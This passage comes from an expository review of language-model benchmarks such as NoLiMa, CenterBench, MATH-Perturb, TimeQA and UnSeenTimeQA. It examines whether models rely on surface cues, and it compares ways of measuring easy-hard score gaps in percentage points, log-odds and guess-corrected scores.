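where s measures how well the hidden sentence matches what the model is looking for, and the sum covers the same measure for everything else in the text. Some invented numbers show how this could produce the pattern. Let e^s be 100,000 for a sentence that repeats the question's words and 1,000 for one that is related only in meaning, and let every irrelevant token count 1. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, the two sentences get weights of 0.99 and 0.50. Among 32,000, they get 0.76 and 0.03. If the text also contains a newspaper sentence that counts 100,000, the weight on the sentence related only in meaning drops below 0.01.

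Modarressi and colleagues did not measure these weights, but Liu (2026) did in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, using five small open models with up to 3 billion parameters. The hidden sentence had the form "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the prompt ended with the same words up to the number, so the overlap was almost complete. Across 126,473 trials, the weight on the hidden sentence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct code lost, depending on the model, while text length accounted for 2% to 8%. These are correlations, since Liu did not change the weights to see whether the answers changed.

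With irrelevant filler, four of the five models scored between 97% and 100% in texts of up to 4,000 tokens, and Liu tested one of them up to 32,000 tokens with the same result. Similarly, Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 98% when the question named the landmark. Length alone has little effect on accuracy in this task when the shared words are present.

Liu also filled the text with other sentences in the same format. Codes for other things, such as a mountain, hardly affected accuracy. But accuracy fell from at least 97% to between 25% and 52% when at least one sentence gave a different code for the river. Liu treats this as competition for attention, but nothing in the set-up shows which code is right, so even a careful person could only guess. The newspaper sentence in NoLiMa is a fairer test of a misleading cue, because the question still has only one answer.

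### Reasoning, citations and newer models

If models struggle to find the relevant sentence, chain-of-thought reasoning should help only as far as it produces better search terms. For example, a model might write that Dresden's landmarks include the Semper Opera House, then look for those words. Modarressi and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for up to three sentences of reasoning. In 32,000-token contexts, its score rose from 56.2 to 60.6 on questions requiring one association and from 25.9 to 34.3 on those requiring two.

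The researchers also tested models trained to reason at length, using the ten pairs that had been hardest in the main test. OpenAI's o1 scored 99.9 on short texts and 31.1 at 32,000 tokens, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 8.9 without reasoning. The comparison favours o1, because Llama's failures had helped to select the ten pairs and o1's had not. But the researchers also capped the reasoning models' output at 1,536 tokens, which may have cut some of them short.

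Newer models do much better on part of the benchmark. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on NoLiMa items about two dietary facts, in texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered every question that required one association, at every length. On questions that required two, such as who cannot eat brandade (a dish of salt cod), GPT-5 scored 93.75% at 1 million characters, Gemini 3 Flash 81.25%, GPT-4.1 75% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 37.5%.

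These figures do not show that the newer models have overcome all of NoLiMa's difficulty. Each figure comes from 16 trials, so one answer changes a score by 6.25 points. The dietary items also seem easier than the rest. GPT-4o scored 93.75% and 87.5% on them at 500,000 characters (roughly 125,000 tokens), but 56.0% on the full set at about that length. Still, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash outperformed the older models on the same items, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the differences on the two-association questions are too large and regular to be chance.

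Banerjee and colleagues' main innovation was to ask models to cite the lines that support their answers. A model that names Stuart and cites the line about Stuart being vegan has at least located the evidence, while one that names him but cites the wrong line may be guessing. With two associations and 1 million characters, Gemini 3 Flash gave the right answer and the right line 93% of the time, GPT-5 81% and GPT-4.1 62%.

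Asking for citations also changed the answers. It raised the scores of Gemini 3 Flash and the Claude Sonnet models on many of the longer texts, but at 200,000 characters it cut GPT-4o's score on two-association questions from 87.5% to 43.75%. A short chain of thought without citations scored higher than citations alone, by an average of 27.2 points on two-association questions and 8.5 points on one-association questions. Asking for both scored higher than citations alone by 12.3 and 2.2 points, respectively. Chain of thought helped more on two-association questions, as one would expect if writing out the intermediate link ("brandade contains fish") gives the model words it can match to the text.

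Small models still struggle on NoLiMa. According to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 30.6 at 4,000 tokens and 4.0 at 32,000. The paper's method raised these scores to 38.0 and 8.3. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that when the passage with the answer was always present, extra passages that a search system had picked for the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages. Search systems look for passages that resemble the question, so models that answer from search results may encounter misleading cues more often than models that read a whole document.

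### Plausible and implausible sentences

A cue can also come from what usually happens in the world. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a reader who ignores the grammar can still guess that the dog did the chasing. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, used such sentences to build CenterBench. Its 360 sentences and 9,720 questions are divided equally between plausible sentences and implausible ones with the same grammar, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." The sentences have six levels of difficulty, and each level adds another clause in the middle, so a level 6 sentence has seven nouns followed by seven verbs.

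These pairs are less closely matched than NoLiMa's. The two sentences in each pair share a grammatical pattern but not their nouns and verbs. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, while a program assembled the implausible ones from lists. As a result, some implausible sentences contain awkward verbs, such as "lane-split past" or "took food orders from", which may make them harder to follow regardless of their meaning.

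The program also added a misleading cue by giving each noun the typical action of the next noun in the sentence. Every noun's usual action therefore still appears, but it belongs to a different noun. Waiters seat people and mailmen deliver mail, and in the example each does the other's job. A model that relies on familiar associations is led to a wrong answer. When asked what the bicycle did in one long sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "cycled around", although the grammar assigns that verb to another vehicle and the bicycle "orbited". CenterBench has no neutral sentences, in which any noun could equally well do any action. Its gaps therefore combine the loss of a helpful cue with the effect of a misleading one, or (1 − r)(c − m) in the notation above.

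Madhusudan and colleagues tested three models with and without extended reasoning. The table gives the scores at level 6. Easy questions ask who did what, and hard ones ask for a chain of causes or consequences.

| Model and mode | Easy, plausible / implausible | Gap | Hard, plausible / implausible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.9 / 43.0 | 37.9 | 18.0 / 15.6 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 94.6 / 91.9 | 2.7 | 58.8 / 60.8 | −2.0 |
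| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.6 / 32.7 | 21.9 | 7.2 / 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 79.1 / 69.0 | 10.1 | 32.7 / 23.6 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.6 / 20.1 | 25.5 | 18.8 / 16.8 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 89.5 / 68.8 | 20.7 | 51.4 / 34.3 | 17.1 |

On the easy questions, reasoning helped all three models more with implausible sentences than with plausible ones, and it nearly closed Claude's gap between the two. Claude had seemed to depend on familiar associations, but it could work out the grammar when it could reason first. A large gap therefore describes how a model answers under particular conditions rather than the limit of its ability.

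On the hard questions, the gap widened for Gemini and DeepSeek with reasoning. Without reasoning, they scored so low on both kinds of sentence that there was hardly any room for a gap, so the widening does not mean that reasoning made them more dependent on plausibility.

The paper's headline figures are gaps of 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek, described as medians over 36 combinations of level and question type. These figures are hard to reconcile with the detailed results for Claude, where most gaps outside the easy questions are less than 5 points. Each figure may instead be the difference between the median plausible and median implausible scores. Averaged over all questions and the three models, the gap at level 6 was a little over 9 points.

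On one type of question, which asked about the consequence of something's involvement, the models without reasoning did worse when the sentence was plausible. They averaged 14.8% on plausible sentences and 20.4% on implausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that when a scene is familiar, models give a likely consequence instead of the one in the sentence. If so, plausibility can help with one question about a sentence and mislead models on another, so it makes little sense to call a sentence "easy" without specifying the question.

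The human comparison was a pilot with 24 volunteers. Three people answered six questions about each of eight sentences, up to level 4. They scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% on the plausible sentences at levels 1 to 4. Plausibility helped at two levels, made no difference at one and hurt at another. The researchers contrast this with the steadily growing gap in the models. But each human score comes from a single sentence, so the variation may reflect the choice of sentences rather than how people read.

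### Problems that look familiar

In mathematics, the misleading cue can be a problem's overall resemblance to one with a well-known solution. One invented example is to find the smallest value of x + 9/x for positive x. A standard inequality gives 6, at x = 3. If 16 replaces 9, the same method gives 8. If a few added words instead require x to be at least 5 in the original problem, the method still appears to give 6, but x = 3 is no longer allowed and the correct answer is 6.8.

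*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. For each one, the researchers wrote a simple variation that the original method still solves and a hard variation that it does not. The simple variation is a control. A model that fails on both may have memorised the original answer or been confused by the new numbers, but neither explains a failure on the hard variation alone.

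OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16.49 points lower on the hard variations than on the originals, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. The researchers found cases in which models applied the familiar method without checking whether it still fitted. A wrong answer of 6 in the invented example would be good evidence of this, because the old method gives 6. The lower total scores are weaker evidence, since a problem that needs a new method may also need a longer or harder solution. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, when AI systems prove major open conjectures, so the sizes of these falls are little evidence about current models.

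### Rewritten dates

Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, rewrote the time expressions in factual questions. They gave the models no passage, so the models had to answer from memory. The questions could therefore share words only with the training data, which the researchers could not inspect. A question with "in 1954" may resemble sentences that a model saw in training, while one with "69 years ago" almost certainly does not.

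One study tested six models on 3,000 questions from ArchivalQA, a collection based on old *New York Times* articles. Each question ended in a year, which the study replaced with a relative date, removed, or moved to the front. With a relative date, the models failed 28% to 50% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. With no date, they failed 40% to 48%.

These percentages exaggerate the harm because they leave out questions that a model got right only after the change. The researchers compared the number of questions the model answered correctly in both versions with the number it answered correctly in the original. In the table of 1,000 items above, accuracy falls from 75% to 65%, a relative fall of 13%, but this method would give 20% because the model still answers only 600 of the original 750 correctly. If a model lost 100 correct answers and gained 100 others, the method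 would report a fall even though accuracy had not changed.

Another experiment in the same paper gives ordinary accuracy for three of the models, on 1,000 other questions from ArchivalQA. The relative falls calculated from it are smaller:

| Model | Relative date, answers lost | Relative date, fall in accuracy | No date, answers lost | No date, fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29.7% | 23.5% | 46.9% | 34.1% |
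| Gemma 2 27B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Command R+ | 34.3% | 18.6% | 40.3% | 23.5% |

The drops in accuracy are still substantial, but they do not all measure the same thing. Without its date, a question about an election may have several correct answers, so a model that gives a different one has not necessarily made a mistake. Other questions have only one possible answer with or without a date. More than half of the models' correct answers stayed correct after the year was removed, which suggests that some questions include a date that is not needed to answer them.

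A second test reversed the questions, so that asking which award the physicist Yoichiro Nambu received in 2008 became asking when he received the Nobel Prize in Physics. For between 47% and 68% of the original questions that the models answered correctly, they did not answer the reversed version correctly. Wallat and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the original answers did not come from a sound grasp of the fact. But the reversed question can be harder. Someone who knows that a footballer played for a certain club in 2006 may not know when he joined and left.

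Moving the date is the only one of these changes that keeps both the question's meaning and the reasoning needed to answer it the same. "What prize did Hemingway win in 1954?" and "In 1954, what prize did Hemingway win?" ask for the same fact in the same words. All six models had slightly higher ordinary accuracy with the date in front, by 0.6% to 4.8% of their original scores. Relative dates had a much larger effect, but they also require the model to know the current year and subtract. Wallat and colleagues checked that the models could answer "What year was 5 years ago?" on its own, but a model that can do that subtraction may still fail to do it when it also has to recall a prize.

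## Other explanations for a fall on the hard questions

TimeQA's easy and hard splits differ in several ways besides the surface cue, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure reliance on that cue alone. Hard questions require a model to know when a fact ended, interpret words such as "before", and often fit a month into a span of years. A model may also remember more of the easy answers from its training. Any of these differences could lower the hard score of a model that never matches wording. Experiments on TimeQA and on invented facts give some idea of how much each one matters.

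### Facts that are hard to date

FiD answered over 64% of the easy questions correctly when the question's date was on the page, and 49% when it was not. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to having to work out when the fact began and ended. But FiD may also have done worse without the date simply because there was no matching date on the page to find.

Comparing the easy and hard questions helps to decide between these explanations. Both test sets have 2,613 answerable questions, and the dataset has roughly one easy and one hard question per segment, so the two splits seem to cover the same facts on the same pages. On the development sets, FiD scored 59.5% on the easy questions and 45.3% on the hard ones. The two scores would have been about the same if vague pages were the whole problem.

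If FiD had done as badly on all the easy questions as on those without their date, this gap would have been about 4 points instead of 14. The cue may therefore account for up to 10 points, though probably fewer, since pages without the date may also be vaguer in other ways. A better test would compare hard questions whose pages give the dates when the fact began and ended with hard questions whose pages do not, but Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison.

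They trace FiD's errors to three main sources but don't count how many come from each. The first is arithmetic, such as when a page mentions May 2010 and then "one year after that". The second is general knowledge, such as knowing that the Olympic Games after London 2012 took place in 2016. The third, which they call termination reasoning, is working out when one fact ended from when the next began. All three concern dating the fact, which happens before comparing it with the question.

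Termination should matter more on the hard questions. In the earlier example of a player who joins one team in 2017 and another in 2019, both years in the question "from 2017 to 2019" appear in the text, but answering the "in 2018" question requires assuming that the first spell lasted until the second began. That assumption is usually safe for sports teams but not for company directorships, since one person can hold several at once. A model that didn't make the assumption would lose points mainly on the hard questions, even though its reasoning was stricter than the reasoning behind the answer key.

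### Dates shifted within the same period

Chen and colleagues' consistency test avoids most of these problems because it keeps the page and the fact the same and changes only the date in the question. Only 66% of the correct predictions held after the change. The model had already answered correctly from the same page, so difficulty in finding or dating the fact is a poor explanation for the other 34%.

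The size of the effect is uncertain. Each question received three new dates. If 66% is the share of all altered questions on which the answer held, about one change in three broke the answer. If it is the share of predictions that held through all three changes, a single change may have broken only 13% of them, since 0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87 is about 0.66.

Chen and colleagues also do not say which split they used. Changing the date in an easy question would usually remove its match with the page, so a lost answer would suggest that the model relied on that match. In a hard question, neither the original date nor the new one matches a boundary, so a lost answer shows that the model is unreliable but not why. Because the test started only from correct answers, some of them must have been lucky guesses that a second attempt would often miss anyway.

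*Temporal Referential Consistency* (2025) compared questions that refer to a time by its date with questions that refer to it by an event. In several languages, language models did not answer the two kinds consistently enough. Replacing a date with an event is a less clean change than shifting the date, because the model must also work out when the event happened. A model that answers correctly about 2012 but not about "the year of the London Olympics" may only lack the date of the Olympics.

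### Wording and precision

The fixed rules that Dai and colleagues built into STAIR produced an answer, right or wrong, for 76.91% of the easy questions and 27.65% of the hard ones without a language model. The paper also gives 76.91% for part of TempReason, so one of the two may be a copying error.

The rules also do more than match dates, since on "in" questions they make the comparison that TimeQA's hard questions are meant to test. Nearly all easy questions ask about intervals that coincide with a fact's boundaries, so the high coverage shows that matching dates is enough for most of the easy split, but not that any particular language model answers them that way. The rules worked from short lists of dated facts, whereas a model given a Wikipedia page has to find the dates first.

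Dai and colleagues attribute the low coverage of the hard questions mainly to their wording. The rules could not interpret phrases such as "between Apr 1987 and Nov 1988" or "after Jan 1996", so the researchers had a language model translate such questions into instructions for the code, without letting the model choose the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, this step raised the exact-match score on the hard questions from 68.3 to 75.0 and cut the share of questions left entirely to the language model from 72% to 37%.

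The hard questions may therefore be difficult partly because their meaning is hard to work out. But the translation step also let code take over comparing the dates, so the 6.7-point gain cannot all be attributed to the wording.

Other hard questions ask for more precision than the facts provide. One asks who employed the engineer Oliver Bulleid in February 1908. The facts list the Great Northern Railway from 1901 to 1908 and Westinghouse from 1908 to 1912. STAIR treats a year without a month as the middle of that year, so it answered Great Northern Railway, but the accepted answer is Westinghouse.

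The same convention worked for a question about which party the politician Louise Mensch belonged to between July and September 1997. The facts list her as Labour until 1997 and Conservative from 1997, and STAIR correctly chose the Conservatives. In both cases, a careful reader could only guess from the facts, because they do not give the month of the change.

Such questions could be fairly common. A random month from a term of L years has about a 1 in L chance of falling in a handover year, or about a quarter for a four-year term. If the page gives only years, the answer for such a month is uncertain. The matching easy question, "from 1908 to 1912", doesn't have this problem. Still, Chen and colleagues' workers scored only 2 points lower on the hard questions, so the full pages must usually give enough detail to answer them, or the workers guessed well.

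### Answers from memory

TimeQA's questions are about people and organisations with Wikipedia pages, which language models have usually seen in training. A question-only test, which leaves out the page, gives an idea of how much they remember. Zhou and colleagues report these scores for two OpenAI models:

| Model and text | Exact match, easy / hard | Gap | Word overlap, easy / hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
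| GPT-3.5, question only | 7.40 / 4.87 | 2.5 | 17.2 / 16.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5, with the page | 30.18 / 21.09 | 9.1 | 44.3 / 30.3 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o, question only | 21.56 / 20.72 | 0.8 | 31.0 / 26.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, with the page | 39.95 / 29.95 | 10.0 | 56.0 / 49.4 | 6.6 |

Giving GPT-4o the page raised its exact-match score by 18.4 points on the easy questions but only 9.2 on the hard ones. Nearly all of the gap between its easy and hard scores therefore comes from how it used the page rather than from remembering more of the easy answers. GPT-3.5 shows the same pattern by both exact match and word overlap, but by word overlap most of GPT-4o's gap is already there without the page. Using the page involves several steps, from finding the right passage to wording the answer, so these scores do not isolate the effect of date matching.

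The question-only scores combine remembered answers with refusals. These models were instructed to reply "no answer" if the context did not contain the answer, and this test had no context. A model that always declined would have scored 11.24% on the easy questions and about 15% on the hard ones. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 11.13% and 13.03%, so it may have declined almost every question.

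Even if GPT-4o declined every unanswerable question, it must also have given the right name for at least 10% of the easy questions and about 6% of the hard ones. It could answer these without reading anything. It may have known many more answers, since the prompt discouraged it from answering without evidence.

Remembered answers tend to shrink the easy-hard gap. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers in each split, whatever is on the page. Only the other questions depend on reading, so the gap becomes

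easy-hard gap = (1 − k)(1 − r)(c − g),

where r is the fraction of questions on which the model performs the intended operation, and c and g are its chances of success from the wording alone with and without the cue. The model in the earlier example, with a gap of 30 points, would have a gap of only 18 if it also remembered 40% of the answers. Memory would widen the gap only if the model remembered considerably more of the easy answers. That could happen, because the dates in easy questions are more likely to appear next to the answer in its training text.

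A model may also rely on memory when it has the page. Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2024), in *UnSeenTimeQA*, tested this by changing the facts. In one version, they replaced the correct answer on the page with another name, so that the footballer Lionel Messi played for "FC Aftermath" in 2010. In another, they also renamed the subject in both the page and the question, so that the player became "Teo Tsiuri". They gave GPT-4 150 questions from each split:

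| Text given to GPT-4 | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 44% | 39% |
| Original page | 74% | 71% |
| Answer replaced | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and subject replaced | 46% | 37% |

With so few questions, the margin of error on the difference between the splits is about 10 points either way, so none of the easy-hard differences in the table is reliable. The falls from the original page to the altered ones are larger. Uddin and colleagues note that the scores in the last row are close to those without a page, and conclude that GPT-4 answers from memorised facts instead of reasoning about time.

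That conclusion goes too far. GPT-4 cannot have learned in training which team Teo Tsiuri played for, so its correct answers in the last row must come mostly from the page. If facts from training had overridden the page and caused its errors in the third row, renaming the subject should have removed the conflict and raised its score. Instead, its score on the hard questions fell by a further 19 points.

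The edits may have made the pages harder to follow, since the researchers replaced only exact matches of each name and could have left one person with two names. They checked by hand and considered such cases negligible. Knowing something about a person may also help a model follow the page, even if the model does not remember the answer.

Better evidence that models can recall such answers comes from two versions of GPT-4, one with training data up to September 2021 and the other up to December 2023. Uddin and colleagues asked both about facts as of 2023, without giving them any text to read. The newer version's accuracy was two to almost three times the older version's, depending on the question set.

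Background knowledge can help even when the answer is new to the model. Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, used GPT-4o to rate questions from nine datasets about time, including TimeQA, on 18 kinds of cognitive demand. They found that performance depended more on the knowledge a question required than on quantitative or logical reasoning. Quantitative reasoning was the single greatest demand in 15 of the 8,530 training questions, and logical reasoning in one. They conclude that these benchmarks largely reward models for "remembering how time typically works". The finding covers the datasets as a group, so it does not show that TimeQA's hard questions need more knowledge than its easy ones.

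### Invented facts

Researchers can rule out remembered answers by making up the facts. Uddin and colleagues built the UnSeenTimeQA benchmark from a standard planning exercise in which trucks and aeroplanes carry packages between places. Each of its ten scenarios has 25 to 33 events, and a program tracks every package's location. A typical question asks where a package is at 10:53 PM. Others ask about its location two hours after a given time, or about what would happen if one event took longer.

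The difficulty depends on which times the text contains. At the easy level, every event has a start and an end time. At the medium level, each event has a start time and a duration, so the reader must add the two to find the end. At the hard level, each event has only a duration, and the reader must add up the durations of the earlier events. The hard level has a serial version, where events follow one another, and a parallel version, where some happen at once. For example, if workers load two packages at the same time, the truck waits only for the slower one.

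| Average accuracy | Easy | Medium | Hard, serial | Hard, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 92.9% | 49.8% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6% | 89.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66.9% | 63.7% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

The models answered 900 questions per level in each of three rounds, while three people answered only 15 per level. Even the easy level requires some comparison of times, since the time in the question may not appear in the text. GPT-4o scored 96.3% on the easy questions that just gave a time, so it could compare times well when the text stated them clearly, even without help from memory.

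Small errors at each step can produce a large fall. GPT-4o's score fell by less than a point with a single addition at the medium level, but by more than 40 points with the long chains at the hard level. Questions involved between 6 and 20 events. A model that handled each event correctly 95% of the time would get only about 51% of 13-event questions right (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51).

The errors that Uddin and colleagues examined fit this explanation. GPT-4o left out an event in 60% of its sampled errors on serial questions and treated simultaneous events as sequential in 70% of those on parallel questions.

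TimeQA's hard questions need far fewer steps than UnSeenTimeQA's, so long chains of reasoning cannot explain much of the gap on TimeQA. But UnSeenTimeQA shows that a model's accuracy can fall much further than people's on hard questions for reasons that have little to do with a missing surface cue.

Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *Test of Time*, used even more abstract facts. They generated random networks of dated facts about entities with names like E69 and relations with names like R17, and asked 2,800 questions about them. They preferred such labels to realistic substitute names, because a model might guess the original person from the surrounding facts. Two of their eight question types each need only one fact for the answer:

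| Question | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did a relation between two entities start or end? | 90.3% | 89.4% | 93.1% |
| Which entity had the relation in a given year? | 47.1% | 65.4% | 72.3% |

Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the second type is harder because the model has to recognise that the year falls within a range. But the two types also differ in how much of the relevant fact they repeat. "At what time did E69 start being the R90 of E22?" repeats both names and the relation, so a search for those words can find the right fact. A question about who was the R17 of E69 in 1932 gives only one of the names, so the model has to check the dates to choose among all the entities that were ever the R17 of E69. As in TimeQA, the harder question gives the model less to match on and also requires it to compare dates.

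The number of facts also mattered. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on networks copied from Wikidata with the names removed, which averaged 25 facts, and 40.3% on networks in which every entity was connected to every other, which averaged 620 facts.

A separate set of 1,850 questions tested calculation with dates. The three models answered only 13.5% to 16% of questions about durations correctly, such as how many days old one person was when another was 400 days old. TimeQA's hard questions rarely require such sums. However, the models scored only 39% to 63% on comparing or ordering dates in different formats, a task closer to fitting "Feb 1985" into a range of years. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scores do show that a failed comparison can come from trouble with dates as well as from pattern matching.

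### New shortcuts on hard questions

A hard split removes one known cue, but a model may use another. For example, it could choose the person whose start date is closest to the date in the question. The model that gave Roland Burris's 1990 job as his position in May 1989 did something similar.

Suppose the Tolby Observatory had a gap between directors, with Ivo Lantz serving from 1983 to 1994, Maren Holt from 1994 to 2001, and Petra Quill from 2003 to 2011. Three ways of answering then give different results:

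| Question | Compare start and end dates | Choose the nearest start date | Choose the latest start date so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was director in 1995? | Holt | Holt | Holt |
| Who was director in 2000? | Holt | Quill | Holt |
| Who was director in 2002? | Nobody | Quill | Holt |

If each term begins when the previous one ends, the nearest-start rule gives the right answer for dates in the first half of a term and the wrong answer for dates in the second half, except in the final term. Researchers can therefore detect the rule by scoring the two halves separately and checking whether the wrong answers name the next person.

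The shifted-date test provides some evidence against this rule. A model that relied on the rule alone would keep a correct answer after about half of all random shifts, and FiD's figure was 66%. If that figure counts only predictions that survived all three shifts, the rule alone would produce about 13%.

Choosing the latest start date up to the date in the question is harder to detect, because it gives the right answer to every "in" question when there are no gaps or overlaps. It involves comparing dates but ignores when each term ended. Questions about gaps can expose it. TimeQA's unanswerable questions ask about gaps only by chance, because most of them come from facts that the workers could not date from the page.

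Adding many unanswerable questions to the training data can create another shortcut. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable questions from 12.4% to 50%, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to decline every question. Declining was much easier to learn than finding the right name, and it was rewarded half the time. Researchers who add such questions therefore need to score them separately from answerable ones.

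A model can also rely on the order of the facts. Fatemi and colleagues gave Gemini Advanced a list of Chelsea football coaches, with the most recent first, and asked who came before Mauricio Pochettino. It correctly named Frank Lampard, who had returned for a short second spell and appeared further down the list. When the researchers replaced the names with labels, it chose the coach on the next line. This is only one example, and the model may have remembered the first answer, but it shows how a model can mistake the next line of a list in date order for the right answer.

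Shuffling the facts tests whether their order affects accuracy, since the dates and the correct answer stay the same. In Test of Time, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 73.6% when the facts were grouped by entity and then sorted by date, and 45.7% when they were shuffled. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 75.0% to 63.0%, and GPT-4 only from 62.6% to 60.7%. Shuffling also separates related facts, so part of the fall may come from the models having to find them.

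Researchers can also ask for the dates behind an answer. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) requires models to include these dates in their explanations, and its time score counts a response as wrong if the dates are missing. A model could still choose a name by a shortcut and copy the dates next to it, but if it answers "Holt, 1994 to 2001" to the question about 2002, the dates show that the answer is wrong.

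Training on hard questions can teach shortcuts too. Abbood and colleagues trained six small models on parts of Test of Time and TRAM, another dataset of questions about time. Scores on the same part of the same dataset rose by 6.8 to 23.1 points. On the matching part of the other dataset, which was supposed to test the same kind of reasoning, scores changed by −3.2 to +1.1 points. The models may have learned the format or quirks of one dataset instead of a general skill. A model that improves on TimeQA's hard questions after training on them should therefore also be tested on questions about time from another source, with different templates and layout.

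## How to interpret the size of a human-model gap

Between TimeQA's easy and hard questions, FiD's score fell by 13.7 points, and the score of DeepSeek-V3 with a chain of thought fell by 9.7. This doesn't establish that the newer model depends less on surface cues, because DeepSeek's fall is the larger of the two on another standard scale, and the samples are too small to show which fall is larger on either scale. The comparison with people is better supported, although it relies on a human test that Chen and colleagues describe in two sentences.

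### Subtracting the human gap

The human easy-hard gap gives an idea of how much harder the hard questions are for readers who understand dates. Subtracting it leaves the part of the fall that is peculiar to the model:

excess gap = model's easy-hard gap − human easy-hard gap.

For FiD in 2021, the difference is 13.7 − 2.0 = 11.7 points. The scores in *AdapTime* give a difference of 15.0 points for GPT-4 answering directly and 7.7 points for DeepSeek-V3 with a chain of thought.

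Comparing each model with people on one split at a time gives the same number. FiD was 28.5 points behind people on the easy questions and 40.2 behind on the hard ones, a difference of 11.7, so most of its shortfall on the hard questions was already there on the easy ones. DeepSeek was 3.7 points behind on the easy questions and 11.4 behind on the hard ones, so about two-thirds of its shortfall on the hard questions is specific to them.

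Subtracting the human gap between easy and hard questions from the model's gap works properly only if the extra difficulty lowers both scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful. A page that omits the year someone left a job might not affect a careful person's score but might lower a model's by several points, even if the model never matches dates. The excess gap includes all such differences along with any reliance on the cue.

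### Points and log-odds

Percentage points are not the only way to measure a fall. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a score of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds of a score p is the natural logarithm of the odds,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

FiD's log-odds were ln(0.605/0.395) = 0.426 on the easy questions and ln(0.468/0.532) = −0.128 on the hard ones, a fall of 0.55. The table also includes a third measure, the growth in the number of wrong answers.

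| | Easy / hard | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.0 / 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.19 | 18% |
| FiD | 60.5 / 46.8 | 13.7 | 0.55 | 35% |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 71.6 / 54.6 | 17.0 | 0.74 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3, chain of thought | 85.3 / 75.6 | 9.7 | 0.63 | 66% |

Of the three models, DeepSeek has the smallest fall in points, the second largest in log-odds and the largest growth in errors. People have the smallest fall in every column, so their ranking does not depend on the scale.

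The scales give different results because of ceiling effects. No score can exceed 100%, so a model near the top has little room to show a gap in points. A log-odds fall of 0.63 lowers a score of 50% to about 35%, but a score of 98% only to about 96%. Ceiling effects alone don't explain the small human gap. If people had fallen from 89.0% by as much as DeepSeek did in log-odds, they would have scored about 81% on the hard questions, but they scored 87.0%.

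Measuring the gap in points or in log-odds is defensible. Cui and colleagues' formula for question difficulty implies that a solver's log-odds of answering correctly equal the solver's ability minus the question's difficulty. If every hard question is harder than its easy counterpart by the same amount, the log-odds fall by that amount for every solver, while the fall in points depends on the solver's accuracy on the easy questions. This is a good reason to use log-odds when comparing how much the hard questions affect different models.

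Percentage points can measure reliance on a surface cue better than log-odds. In the earlier calculation, one reader fell back on the wording for 60% of questions and another for 5%, a 12-to-1 ratio that matches their gaps of 30 points and 2.5 points. In log-odds, their falls are 1.53 and 1.12, which makes the two readers look rather similar. Log-odds also magnify small differences near 100%. Going from 99% to 98% is a fall of 0.70, more than FiD's entire fall.

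The results for GPT-4 with a chain of thought show why neither number should be read alone. Xiong and colleagues report that it scored 66.2% on the easy questions and 61.8% on the hard ones. This is a log-odds fall of 0.19, the same as people's, but the model still missed a third of the easy questions.

### Correcting for "no answer"

A program that replied "no answer" to every test question would score 12.8% on the easy ones and 15.1% on the hard ones, a gap of −2.3 points, without reading a word. Test theory has a standard way to allow for such free marks. The version in *Lost in Benchmarks* (2025), which applies the theory to language models, is

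P = u + (1 − u) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the solver's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a measures how sharply the question separates strong solvers from weak ones, and u is the chance of success by guessing. Setting u to the score of the "no answer" program and solving for the rest gives a corrected score:

corrected score = (score − u) / (1 − u).

For FiD, this is (60.5 − 12.8) / 87.2 = 54.7% on the easy questions and (46.8 − 15.1) / 84.9 = 37.3% on the hard ones.

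| | Corrected fall in points | Corrected fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| FiD | 17.4 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 20.9 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chain of thought | 11.9 | 0.69 |

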